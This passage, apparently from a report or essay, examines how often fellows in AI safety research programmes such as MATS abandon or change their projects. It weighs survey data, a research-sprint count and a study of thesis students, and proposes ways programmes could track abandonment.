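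Some indirect evidence suggests that changes of direction were common. At the end of the summer 2023 term, 75 per cent of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field, more than at the start. The following winter, the number fell during the term. MATS suggested that the winter fellows had chosen publishable projects more deliberately, instead of "pivoting repeatedly", and said this matched what its staff had seen. But the winter term was also two weeks longer and had different mentors, and fellows' opinions about their careers are a very indirect measure of how many projects they dropped.

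The nearest thing to a count comes from Nanda's research sprint in the same winter. Only ten of the 30 trainees entered the main term, so about ten of the fifteen sprint projects didn't continue in his stream. Some of those pairs may have finished their work elsewhere, and the sprint selects people as well as projects, so two-thirds is an upper limit on the share abandoned in this group. This figure doesn't cover projects dropped after the main term begins.

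Buehler and colleagues' study of thesis students is a rough outside comparison. Four of the 37 students (11 per cent) had still not finished two semesters after the study began, although they needed the thesis for their honours degree and already had a topic. Fellows have much less time, and many start without a settled question, so an abandonment rate below 11 per cent among fellows would be surprising.

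Programmes could measure abandonment with little extra work, because they already collect most of what they need. MATS, for example, has a research plan from the middle of each term and a poster from the end. Someone who reads both could sort projects by whether the fellow kept the question, narrowed it, switched to a smaller version or replaced it. The reader should record the result per project as well as per fellow, and check for publications a year later.

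That would still miss the projects that fellows drop in the first five weeks, which may be most of the abandoned ones. Streams where mentors pitch projects have a list from the first week, so a programme could start counting earlier there. The research managers who meet fellows every week could also note the date and reason whenever a project ends, and MATS could publish the totals without naming anyone. Fellows would have to trust that an abandoned project won't count against them when they apply for an extension, or they will describe changes of direction as refinements.
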